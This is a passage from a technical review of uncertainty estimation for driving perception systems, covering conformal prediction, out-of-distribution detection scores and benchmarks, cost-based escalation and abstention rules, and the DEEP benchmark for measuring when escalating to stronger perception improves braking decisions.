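Kumar and colleagues write that the system abstains when $-\log p(y)$ exceeds the second threshold, but they do not specify which label $y$ is when the system runs. A car cannot use the true level, which it does not know. If $y$ is the predicted level, the rule only sets a minimum confidence. A threshold of 0.5, for instance, means abstaining whenever confidence is below 61%, so the system would not abstain on the flooded underpass, where its confidence was 97%. The paper reports high detection results, with an AUC of up to 0.995 on ImageNet, but they are hard to apply to driving without knowing which label produced them.

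### Weighted and continually updated versions

If the mix of familiar scenes changes, weighting can restore the guarantee. Each calibration scene $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how common such a scene is now compared with how common it was during calibration. Suppose the calibration set has 900 day scenes and 99 night scenes, and the car then moves to a service where half of the driving is at night. Each day scene gets a weight of 0.56 and each night scene 5.05. The limit $\hat q$ is then the score below which 95% of the total weight lies, instead of 95% of the scenes. The price is precision, because the 999 weighted scenes carry about as much information as 357 equally weighted ones.

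*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for this kind of weighting. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, so replacing the detector would invalidate the weighting. The calibration data must also cover the new inputs, since flood scenes, for example, can't be given more weight if the data contains none.

With exact weights, the method would still handle the flood safely. The new scene's own weight also counts towards the total, as if its score were infinite. If this weight is more than 5% of the total, the limit becomes infinite and the set contains all four levels. When the 999 calibration weights add up to 999, any scene with a weight above about 53 exceeds that 5%. But a system has to estimate the weights, and it will give the flooded underpass a high weight only if it detects that the scene is new.

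Another approach updates the error allowance after every scene. The system starts with $\alpha_1=0.05$ and then uses

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.05-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest set missed the true level and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers the allowance and makes the next sets larger. If the allowance reaches zero or below, the set contains every level. The long-run error rate then approaches 5% whatever scenes arrive, with no need for exchangeability. With $\gamma=0.01$, the average over 10,000 scenes is within about one percentage point of the target.

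This guarantee applies only to the average over time, so several errors can still occur in a row at the start of a new condition. With $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.0095. If the allowance starts at 0.05, the system could underestimate six flooded scenes in a row before the allowance falls below zero and the system switches to level 4.

Even this requires the system to learn each scene's true level straight away, and a moving car has no human annotations to calculate it from. The car could run its strongest setting on some scenes and substitute the result, but this uses extra energy and fails where the strong setting also misses the object. Labels for rare failures usually arrive much later. Martí-Pérez plans to use cases from Waymo's disengagement reports to calibrate a model that predicts detection quality, which would help with similar scenes on later drives.

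## Out-of-distribution detection: recognising that a scene is new

Conformal prediction and confidence corrections fail on an unseen kind of scene unless the system can detect that the scene is new, which is what out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to do. An OOD detector, or novelty detector, gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most novelty detectors are trained only on familiar scenes and need no difficulty labels. The best ones detect snow, dense fog or the streets of another country almost every time. They are less reliable when a scene is ordinary apart from one small object. Daylight and light traffic are also most likely to mislead a scene classifier in such scenes.

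### Novelty and difficulty

Whether a scene is new does not determine whether it is hard to classify. The table gives an example of each combination of novelty and difficulty for a classifier trained in a large city.

| | Easy for the object detector | Hard for the object detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A dry suburban street in sunshine | A crowded junction on a wet night |
| **New** | An empty desert road | An overturned lorry on a sunny motorway |

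The difficulty classifier was trained on labelled examples of both familiar scenes, so it will usually judge their difficulty correctly. It has no examples of the new scenes, so it may overestimate the difficulty of the desert road and underestimate that of the motorway with the overturned lorry. A perfect novelty detector would flag the lorry, but it would also needlessly flag the desert road, and it would not flag the wet junction, where the object detector is about to miss a person.

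*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at predicting a model's mistakes. A car therefore needs both an OOD detector and a way to predict its classifier's mistakes, and should escalate when either one flags a scene.

Researchers also differ on what counts as new. In *COOkeD* (2025), only a new class of object counts. A change of weather doesn't, because a good classifier should still recognise the objects. This convention doesn't suit difficulty levels, since every scene, however strange, belongs to one of the four levels and no new class can appear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also includes changes of context, such as a car taking a tunnel under a river because the bridge is closed. For a scene classifier, it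 makes sense to count new objects, weather and contexts as new if the training set lacks them.

### Five novelty scores

The simplest novelty score is one minus the classifier's confidence:

$$1-\max_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of level $k$. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach but acknowledge that this score still competes with the best on standard tests.

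Softmax discards the overall size of the logits $z_k$. The energy score keeps it:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

High energy suggests a new scene. The classifier gave 98% confidence for both the sunny street (logits of 9 and 5) and the ash-covered street (logits of −5 and −9), but their energies were −9.0 and 5.0. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, energy works less well for detecting a strange object on an ordinary street, because most familiar features are present.

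Distance scores use the encoding $f(x)$ instead of the logits. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average encoding of the training scenes at level $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how much the encodings normally vary. Suppose an encoding has two unrelated features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A scene that differs from the average by 10 in the first feature gets a score of 1, while one that differs by only 5 in the second gets 25, because that feature rarely varies so much. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest training scenes. Both are cheap, because the classifier has already calculated the encoding. Both also fail if the encoder merges new scenes with familiar ones, which distance-aware networks try to prevent.

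An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. If $\hat x$ is the rebuilt picture, the reconstruction error is

$$R(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2.$$

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) identifies two assumptions behind this score: the network rebuilds new pictures of familiar things well, and it rebuilds strange things badly. Either can be false. A perfect copy shifted by one pixel has a large error, and Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) warn in *AD4AD* that autoencoders often rebuild strange regions well. In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on clear daytime streets and found that its errors barely separated day from night.

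The last score measures disagreement between $N$ separately trained networks:

$$D(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\bigl(p^{(n)}\bigr),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Here $p^{(n)}$ is the output of network $n$, $\bar p$ is the average output, and the entropy $H$ is high when probability is spread evenly. For the two networks in the section on confidence, both terms are 0.69 at the ambiguous junction, so the disagreement is zero. On the strange scene, where each network gave 95% probability to a different level, the first term is still 0.69 but the second falls to 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. Unlike confidence, this score can separate ambiguity from novelty, but the car has to run every network.

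### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unusual pictures. The training loss has two parts:

$$L=\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{familiar scene}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr)}_{\text{outlier}},$$

where $y$ is the true level of the familiar scene $x$, $x'$ is an outlier, $K$ is the number of levels and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers matter. With four levels, the second part is smallest, at 1.39, when each gets 25%. If the network gives the outlier 97% for level 1 and 1% for each other level, it rises to 3.46.

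Engineers can make outliers for driving scenes by pasting cut-out objects into street images. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes objects from a general photograph collection, resizes them at random and pastes them at random positions. This produces thousands of odd objects with little effort, but a network may learn to detect the pasted edges or wrong lighting, which a real object on the road won't have.

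Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the detection of most new categories in their tests, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A scene classifier trained this way might become unsure about ordinary streets in unfamiliar light, which would mostly waste energy in a car that escalates when unsure.

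One experiment added an extra class for outliers. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a traffic scene classifier trained with cardboard boxes as outliers may recognise crates as unfamiliar, but not a loose horse.

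### AUROC and false alarms

In this section, AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) is the chance that a new scene gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. It summarises the ranking across all possible thresholds, but a car has to use a single threshold.

Researchers therefore also report FPR95, a name used for two different measures. One is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar scenes the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of new ones. The other is the false acceptance rate from the section on confidence, which is the share of new scenes the detector misses when its threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

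A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when it is set to detect most new scenes. Suppose a detector separates 90% of new scenes perfectly from familiar ones, but the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as familiar scenes. Its AUROC is 0.95. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes, it detects 5% of the difficult group and misses 9.5% of all new scenes. To detect 95% of new scenes, it has to detect half of the difficult group, which means flagging half of all familiar scenes.

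A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car that classifies one scene per second, because it produces about 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds on average. If one scene in 10,000 is new, about 36 new scenes occur in 100 hours of driving. A detector that catches 95% of them gives about 34 correct alarms and 18,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 530 is correct.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. In the earlier example, the low setting uses 1 unit of computation, the high setting uses 4, and 60% of scenes get the low setting. Switching to the high setting on every alarm would raise average computation only from 2.2 to 2.29 units. But a car can't brake or call for its driver 180 times an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of 0.03%, far below the 5% at which researchers usually compare detectors.

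The system could also wait for three alarms in a row. This would leave about one false alarm every two hours if errors were independent, but consecutive scenes look alike, so a tunnel that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger thirty. At 72 km/h, the car also travels 40 metres during the two extra seconds of waiting.

### Whole-scene detection on driving data

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could separate ordinary German street images from the Cityscapes dataset from several kinds of new images. The table gives the AUROC for four methods.

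| Method | Real obstacles on the road | Artificial objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Encoder trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Encoder with broader training | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two methods used a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Energy did no better than guessing, although it might do better with a network that classifies whole scenes. The other two methods used encoders that had never trained for the driving task, and a model of how common each encoding is among the familiar images. The last method's encoder came from Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions. At a 5% false alarm rate, this method missed 16% of the scenes with real obstacles and at most 2% of the other new scenes.

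A smaller version of that encoder, a Swin-T, also missed 16% of the obstacle scenes. EneAD's classifier is the same type of network, so adding such a detector to EneAD would mean roughly one more encoder run per scene. That is acceptable if the strong perception setting uses much more than this, but it reduces the saving.

Distance to nearby training images worked far better for Schmidt and colleagues than for Keser and colleagues. Schmidt's group averaged a segmentation network's features over the whole image and measured the distance to the 50th nearest training image. The AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for Indian streets, rain, a different German dataset, and a mix of real fog, night, rain and snow, but 0.85 for artificial fog. The two studies used different networks and partly different images, so a good result with one network is weak evidence that a distance score will work with another.

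Average uncertainty did much worse. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the uncertainty that a segmentation network gave to the pixels of each image. On Indian streets, one network had an AUROC of 0.10, meaning that it was less uncertain about the unfamiliar street than about the familiar one in nine out of ten comparisons. A second network reached 0.70 on the same images but only 0.45 on the mix of bad weather and night. This is some of the best evidence from driving that a network can be more confident on new scenes than on familiar ones, though these networks label pixels rather than difficulty.

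High scores can also come from irrelevant differences between datasets. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones and got an AUROC of about 1.0. But the clean roads came from Cityscapes and the damaged ones from a dataset recorded with other cameras in other countries. They conclude that the detector had mainly learned to tell the datasets apart, and it also reacted to ordinary lane markings. The near-perfect results on Indian streets may also reflect differences between datasets. A fairer test would use the same camera for both groups.

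Novelty correlates somewhat with perception errors. Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained in Germany on Indian streets, where it scored 43.6 out of 100 overall and 49.4 on the quarter of images that looked most familiar. Discarding the other three quarters gained only about six points, so most of the difficulty remained. Ranjbar and colleagues found that segmentation errors rose with distance from clear daytime training scenes but varied widely among scenes at similar distances, perhaps because some night streets are well lit.

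### New scenes that resemble familiar ones

*COOkeD* distinguishes near-OOD images, which differ from the training data only in content, from far-OOD images, which also differ strongly in appearance. A strange object on a familiar street is near-OOD, while the same object on a snow-covered street in another country is far-OOD and much easier to recognise as new.

Keser and colleagues' results follow this pattern. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best encoders missed no new scenes when both the surroundings and the objects were new, but the lowest miss rate was 16% when only the objects were new, as in the test with real obstacles. Stronger changes were also easier to detect. The Grounding DINO encoder caught all images with dense fog but missed 36% of those with light fog. It caught nearly all images with raindrops on the lens but missed about 35% of those in which rain was visible only in the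 surroundings.

Failing to detect light fog may do little harm, since the segmentation models that Schmidt and colleagues tested lost only a few points in it. Missing a near-OOD object can do more harm, because such an object can make the scene far more dangerous while changing the picture only slightly.

Errors in benchmarks can make near-OOD detection look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly new images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

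### A small unknown object in an ordinary street

Whole-scene scores often average features over the picture, so a small object has little effect on them. Suppose an encoder divides a stitched picture into 2,048 cells, and a loose horse raises one feature by 5 units in 10 of them, about 0.5% of the picture. The average rises by 10 × 5 / 2,048 = 0.024. If the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 across ordinary streets, the horse shifts it by only a quarter of a standard deviation, while fog that raises the feature by just 0.5 in every cell shifts it by five standard deviations.

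Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar effect when they covered part of each picture with a white box to imitate a sensor fault. Their detector detected larger boxes more easily. They left out boxes covering less than 0.7% of the picture because the detector did not find them reliably, and the horse covers less of its picture than that.

Taking the highest cell score instead of the average would keep the horse detectable, but any of the 2,048 cells could then cause a false alarm on an ordinary street. If the cells are independent, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per scene means each cell can cause one only about once in 41,000 scenes. Odd reflections, posters and half-hidden objects are common on ordinary streets and could cause false alarms more often than that.

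Given this, the AUROC of 0.95 that Keser and colleagues measured on real obstacles is surprisingly high. Their encoder came from a model trained to find objects, so its features may preserve small ones unusually well. But the researchers compared obstacle images with ordinary Cityscapes images, not with images of the same streets without the obstacles, so the score may partly reflect differences between the streets.

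### Detecting single odd objects

Some detectors score each part of the image for novelty. Genilotti and colleagues tested eight of them on AnoVox, a synthetic dataset with 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. About 15% of the frames contain a strange object in a critical position. The detectors learned only from normal frames. The table shows four combinations of method and encoder. The third column gives average precision, a measure of how precisely the detector located the object, where 1 is perfect.

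| Detector | AUROC for whole frames | Locating the object | Time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-Dinomaly | 0.99 | 0.66 | 19 ms | 38 MB |
| PatchCore, small encoder | 0.99 | 0.05 | 50 ms | 38 MB |
| STFPM, medium encoder | 0.93 | 0.42 | 35 ms | 177 MB |
| PaDiM, large encoder | 0.98 | 0.28 | 24 s | 3,900 MB |

Tiny-Dinomaly uses a fixed encoder and a second network that learns to reproduce the encoder's features on normal frames. Where the second network fails to reproduce them, the frame probably contains something new. The method can process 20 frames a second on the ordinary Intel processor used in the test. PatchCore detects that a frame is strange but rarely marks the right place, and Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring the position of each patch. Poor localisation matters little for escalation, but a braking decision depends on whether the object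 is in the car's lane.

The Dinomaly maps repeatedly missed tiny or distant objects and often marked the wrong area on curved roads. At 72 km/h, a car may not have enough time to stop if the detector recognises a strange object only at close range. The high frame-level results come from only ten simulated scenes, so the normal test frames probably resembled the training frames. Real roads are more varied and would probably cause more false alarms.

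Bad weather can make unfamiliar objects harder for some detectors to find. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to images with small obstacles on the road. When set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, one network also wrongly flagged 26% of the other pixels in clear air and 45% in the lightest fog. A second network wrongly flagged between 15% and 18% at every fog density.

### Vision-language models and their running cost

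Some strange situations consist entirely of familiar objects. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes driving systems that mistook a full moon for a traffic light and a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may recognise such a situation from general knowledge. But the paper found that existing models, when prompted, often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms. It proposes having people check the models' answers and then training a smaller model on the checked answers.

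The wording of the question strongly affects the model's answer. In *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a model asked about safety called every frame dangerous, giving a 100% detection rate and a 100% false-alarm rate. When asked what it saw, the model mentioned the relevant road users in 81.2% of the anomalous frames and 79.5% of the normal ones, but it did not identify what was unusual about their behaviour.

Vision-language models can also judge difficulty directly. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rank road users by how hard their movements were to predict, then compared the ranking with a prediction network's errors. Their best version put 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A second prediction network did no better than guessing on the same measure, so one network's errors may be a poor standard.

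High computing requirements are a serious obstacle for a system meant to save energy. *Cerberus* (2025), which is about video monitoring in general, reports that CLIP, a fairly light model that matches images to text, takes about twice as long as a fast object detector and uses three times the memory. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters took 8.48 seconds, a nearly twentyfold increase, during which a car at 72 km/h travels about 170 metres.

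Runwal and colleagues cut the processing time of their model, which also has 7 billion parameters, from about 25 seconds per frame to about half a second on a high-end desktop graphics card. They used faster attention calculations and, in some versions, less precise numbers. They propose running the model once or twice a second alongside the main driving software, where it can trigger a safe fallback.

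On video clips from a British hazard perception test, the best version detected 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%. It also flagged 84 of 180 normal clips, or 47%. If the rate were the same in ordinary driving, a car that made one judgement every two seconds would get 840 false alarms an hour. A version that stored each of the model's weights in four bits was about a tenth faster but detected only 11% of the hazards, although the same compression had worked comparatively well on single photographs. Engineers therefore have to repeat the safety test after every change made for speed.

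Runwal and colleagues set goals of at least 90% detection and at least 80% precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They write that the system meets the precision goal with 82.8% in a test on photographs, but 79% of those photographs showed damaged roads, so flagging every one would have given 79% precision. On the video clips, precision was 38%. Newer or larger models may well do better, but a larger model needs more computing power in the car.

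### The wrong-questions criticism

Li and colleagues argue that, among the common novelty scores, distance scores measure whether a picture has unusual features, while confidence and energy scores measure how strongly the network favours its known classes. Neither property is the same as novelty, so the scores can miss a new picture that has ordinary features and is classified confidently. They can also flag a familiar picture that has unusual features and is classified with little confidence. Li and colleagues consider this a basic flaw that better thresholds or larger networks can't remove.

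In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When shown dogs, it encoded them almost exactly like cats, a case of feature collapse. Mahalanobis distance separated new images from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To measure how much information an encoder loses, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encodings of both familiar and new pictures. A real detector can't be trained on the new pictures it will encounter, so this classifier's performance is an approximate upper limit for any distance score. Even with a very large encoder trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard set of new categories. Actual detectors did considerably worse, largely because they gave weight to unhelpful features. Keeping only the most useful features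 raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set of new pictures made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them in advance.

Low confidence does not reliably show that a picture is new, because a network can also be unsure about familiar pictures that are ambiguous. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish these photographs from pictures of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks are also often confident about unfamiliar pictures. The network was as confident about pictures of striped textures, which it had never trained on, as about familiar photographs.

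Disagreement between networks becomes a less reliable sign of a new scene as the amount of familiar training data grows, because plausible networks agree more and more, even about pictures unlike any of that data. Li and colleagues tested an approximate version of this method and found that it got worse at detecting novelty as they added training examples. A car company that collected more data from ordinary driving could therefore make its disagreement score less useful.

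One might instead model directly how common each scene is. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that this is also a different question. Suppose familiar scenes have a value drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and new scenes from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar scenes treats −2 and 2 as equally rare, although a value of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. Ranking scenes simply by their value gives 0.92, the best possible result. That ranking follows the ratio

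$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{new})}{P(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

which nobody can calculate without some idea of what new scenes look like.

Detecting unfamiliar scenes also conflicts with making perception robust, because engineers want a network to give the same answer for a street in sunshine and in drizzle. The better they succeed, the less the network's output shows that the weather has changed.

### Replies to the criticism

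An imperfect detector can still be useful. Keser and colleagues caught most new driving scenes with an encoder trained far more broadly than a scene classifier. Broader training reduces the problem that Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats, because it pushes the encoder to learn many more distinctions. It doesn't remove the problem, since some errors remained in Keser and colleagues' tests even with the very large encoder, and driving benchmarks contain only the kinds of novelty that their makers thought of.

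*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes its finding as complementary. Some poor results come from faulty benchmarks and disappear once researchers correct those benchmarks, but the limits Li and colleagues describe also apply to clean ones.

Another approach is to predict whether the model will fail on a scene, rather than whether the scene is new. According to *OODBench* (2026), recent research has moved in this direction, from finding new classes to finding inputs that a model misclassifies. This suits a car better, because an empty desert road may be new but needs no alarm. But a failure predictor has to learn from known failures, and its accuracy can drop in new conditions, as happened in unfamiliar weather with the detector of overlooked people.

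*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third check for aircraft, which tests whether the model's internal representation contains the features that its answer should rest on. If a landing system estimates its position without representing those features, the aircraft should discard the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high. The check would work less well for a difficulty classifier that relies on daylight and light traffic, because a quiet, sunny motorway with an overturned lorry has both features and would pass. Engineers would first have to train the classifier to base its answer on what makes a scene hard.

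## Fallback: when to override the classifier and what to do instead

When a classifier's output seems unreliable, a driving system can use a fallback instead of the level the classifier chose. The simplest fallback is to switch to the strongest perception setting, as EneAD does when the results of its dropout passes vary too much. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many resources an unnecessary run uses, how serious a missed hazard would be, and how much the stronger setting improves the driving.

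### The cost rule

In the cost rule from the first section, $p$ is the probability that a scene is hard, $O$ the cost of an overestimate and $U$ the cost of an underestimate. The system should escalate when

$$p>\frac{O}{O+U}.$$

If, for illustration, a miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted run, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Acting on the less probable answer can be right, just as a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

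Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The strong setting uses the same energy on a hard scene as on an easy one, yet the rule sets its cost on a hard scene to zero. This is consistent only if $U$ is the net cost of not escalating, which is the harm from the miss minus the energy saved.

Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as it is and applying the threshold afterwards. This also lets engineers change the relative weight of the two errors without retraining. They could instead build that weight into the training data. Elkan proves that keeping only one in 50 of the easy training scenes would move the threshold from 50% to 1/51 for a classifier that picks the more probable of two answers, but found that such changes have little effect on two standard kinds of classifier.

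### When the estimated probability is too low

The rule is only as reliable as the classifier's estimate. If the classifier assigns a flooded underpass a 0.1% probability of being hard, the system stays in the low-compute setting.

A novelty detector can correct this if engineers convert its score into a probability $q$ that the scene is new. Let $h$ be the share of new scenes that are hard. The combined estimate is

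$$p_{\text{total}}=(1-q)\,p+q\,h.$$

If $q$ is 5% and $h$ is 60%, the estimate rises to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.1%, and the system escalates. These numbers are also illustrative, although 60% is close to the earlier rough estimate for a change as large as a new dataset. Nearly all of the 3.1% comes from the novelty term, so the classifier's false confidence hardly affects the result.

An alarm from a novelty detector may be much weaker evidence than this. In the earlier example, one scene in 10,000 was new and only one alarm in 530 was correct, so after an alarm, $q$ is about 0.2%. The combined estimate is then also about 0.2%, and if a miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted run, the system should ignore the alarm. It should escalate only if a miss is at least 470 times as bad. That is a reasonable assumption when a wasted run uses a fraction of a joule, but less so when the response is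 to brake.

The estimate can also be wrong because hard scenes have become more common. If $b$ is their share in the training data and $b'$ their share now, Elkan's correction amounts to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the training scenes were level 4, but 60% of scenes in a wet winter are. If the classifier gives a scene a 1% probability of level 4, the corrected probability is 4.3%, which is above the threshold. The correction assumes that hard scenes look the same as before and are only more frequent, so it cannot help with a kind of scene the classifier was never trained on.

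### Abstaining when unsure

A classifier abstains when it returns "unknown" instead of a level. Let $c$ be its confidence and $\lambda$ the cost of abstaining, where a wrong answer costs 1. Answering has an expected cost of $1-c$, so the classifier should abstain when

$$c<1-\lambda.$$

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls this Chow's rule and traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits a later paper of Chow's with setting out the trade-off, in which a higher threshold should mean fewer wrong answers but more abstentions. Chow's rule treats all wrong answers alike, so the cost rule suits difficulty levels better. Another option is conformal prediction, which moves the system to the highest level that the classifier has not ruled out.

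Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, tested a classifier that can abstain, first on a familiar street in Ann Arbor and then on recordings made elsewhere from an instrumented bicycle. It sorts individual vehicles into six body types, such as minivan and pickup truck, but does not classify scenes or estimate difficulty. It returns "unknown" when its confidence is below 60%, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives if an "unknown" is 40% as bad as a wrong answer.

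| Result | Familiar street | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles tested | 3,805 | 311 |
| Correct | 93.9% | 88.7% |
| "Unknown" | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Wrong type | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Minivans called "unknown" | 3 of 126 (2.4%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| Minivans given a wrong type | 8 of 126 (6.3%) | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |
| F1 score for minivans | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Padmanaban and Feng count "unknown" as a miss when they calculate the F1 score. They attribute the drop in F1 for minivans mainly to abstention rather than wrong labels, and conclude that the threshold works as intended. Their counts only partly support this, because although the classifier abstained more often in the new locations, its share of wrong labels also nearly doubled.

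With only sixteen minivans, the true abstention rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The results for the familiar street may also be inflated, because 1,918 of the training images came from footage of that street.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy after an arbitrary change in the data if it has to answer every time. It describes a theoretical approach, PQ learning, that avoids this limit by abstaining. PQ learning uses labelled examples of familiar data and unlabelled examples of new data, and is designed to make few errors on the new data and abstain rarely on the familiar data. A car company could therefore record unlabelled video in a new city before letting a classifier choose settings there. This would not help with the first flooded underpass, because the company would have no recordings of one.

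### Testing the strongest setting: the DEEP benchmark

The car still has to drive after the classifier abstains, and switching to the strongest setting may not be enough. EneAD's strongest setting reached a detection score of 0.72 on level 4 scenes, below the target of 0.74. Pham and Ho built the DEEP (Decision Evaluation for Escalated Perception) benchmark to measure whether escalation leads to better decisions.

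#### Decision value

The benchmark runs a cheap and a full version of perception on the same frame. In most tests, these are one detector at two image resolutions, such as 320 and 640 pixels. A fixed controller or planner turns each output into a decision, and a loss function scores the decision against the annotated scene. The decision value of escalating frame $i$ is

$$V_i=L(\text{decision from cheap output})-L(\text{decision from full output}).$$

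A positive value means that escalation improved the decision, and a negative value means that it made the decision worse.

The braking loss is mainly the squared shortfall when the car brakes less than the scene requires. Braking too hard adds only 0.12 times the squared excess, and each change of command adds a small amount. In the frame where the full version detected a bus outside the car's path, the scene required no braking, but the controller braked at 6 m/s². The loss rose from 0 to 0.12 × 36 + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44, so the decision value was −4.44.

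If the scene had instead required braking at 6 m/s² and only the full version had detected the obstacle, the lighter version's loss would have been 36 and the full version's 0.12, giving a decision value of 35.88. One such case outweighs eight false alarms like the one the bus caused.

#### The budgeted oracle

Pham and Ho compare each method of choosing frames with an oracle, which knows every decision value in advance and can escalate only a limited number of frames. Suppose five frames have decision values of 36, 3, 0, −4 and −9, and the oracle can escalate at most two. It chooses the first two and gains 39. Escalating all five would gain only 26, and choosing two at random would gain 10.4 on average. With a limit of three, the oracle would still gain 39, because no other frame has a positive decision value.

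No car could use the oracle, since it needs both outputs and the annotations. But it shows how much a better method of choosing frames could gain.

#### How often escalation helps

Most escalations do not change the loss. In the smaller nuScenes test, escalation changed the braking loss in 273 of 3,376 frames, improving the decision in 165 and worsening it in 108. The 34–62% range for harmful escalations is calculated only from cases where the loss changed. The table shows four of the tests. PDM-Closed is a published planner, and NAVSIM is the planning benchmark described earlier.

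| Test | Inputs affected | Of these, made worse | Loss removed by escalating everything | Loss removed by the oracle (at most 20% escalated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34.2% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 of 3,376 | 39.6% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| nuScenes, 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 46.9% | 1.1% | 31.4% |
| NAVSIM, PDM-Closed | 1,004 of 12,146 | 62.1% | 1.3% | – |

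On all 850 nuScenes scenes, the effect of escalating everything was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −18.3% to +17.4%. The eight scenes with the largest effects were all at night, and seven of them came from only two recordings. The 85-scene test had no night or rain scenes, so its better result is weak evidence for how escalation performs in the conditions where a car most needs a fallback.

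In the 85-scene test, Pham and Ho also replaced the estimated distances of correctly detected objects with the true ones. With this change, harmful escalations usually involved a new false detection. The controller reacted to a new false detection in 76% of the worsened frames and 29% of the improved ones. The full version found an object that the car needed to brake for in 6% of the worsened frames and 62% of the improved ones.

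The result for 850 scenes also depends on how the benchmark defines necessary braking. The standard rule requires the car to be able to stop behind any object in its path, even a vehicle that is driving away. When Pham and Ho allowed for the distance a moving vehicle needs to brake, escalating everything removed 7.0% of the loss (interval 2.8% to 11.1%) and still made 47% of decisions worse.

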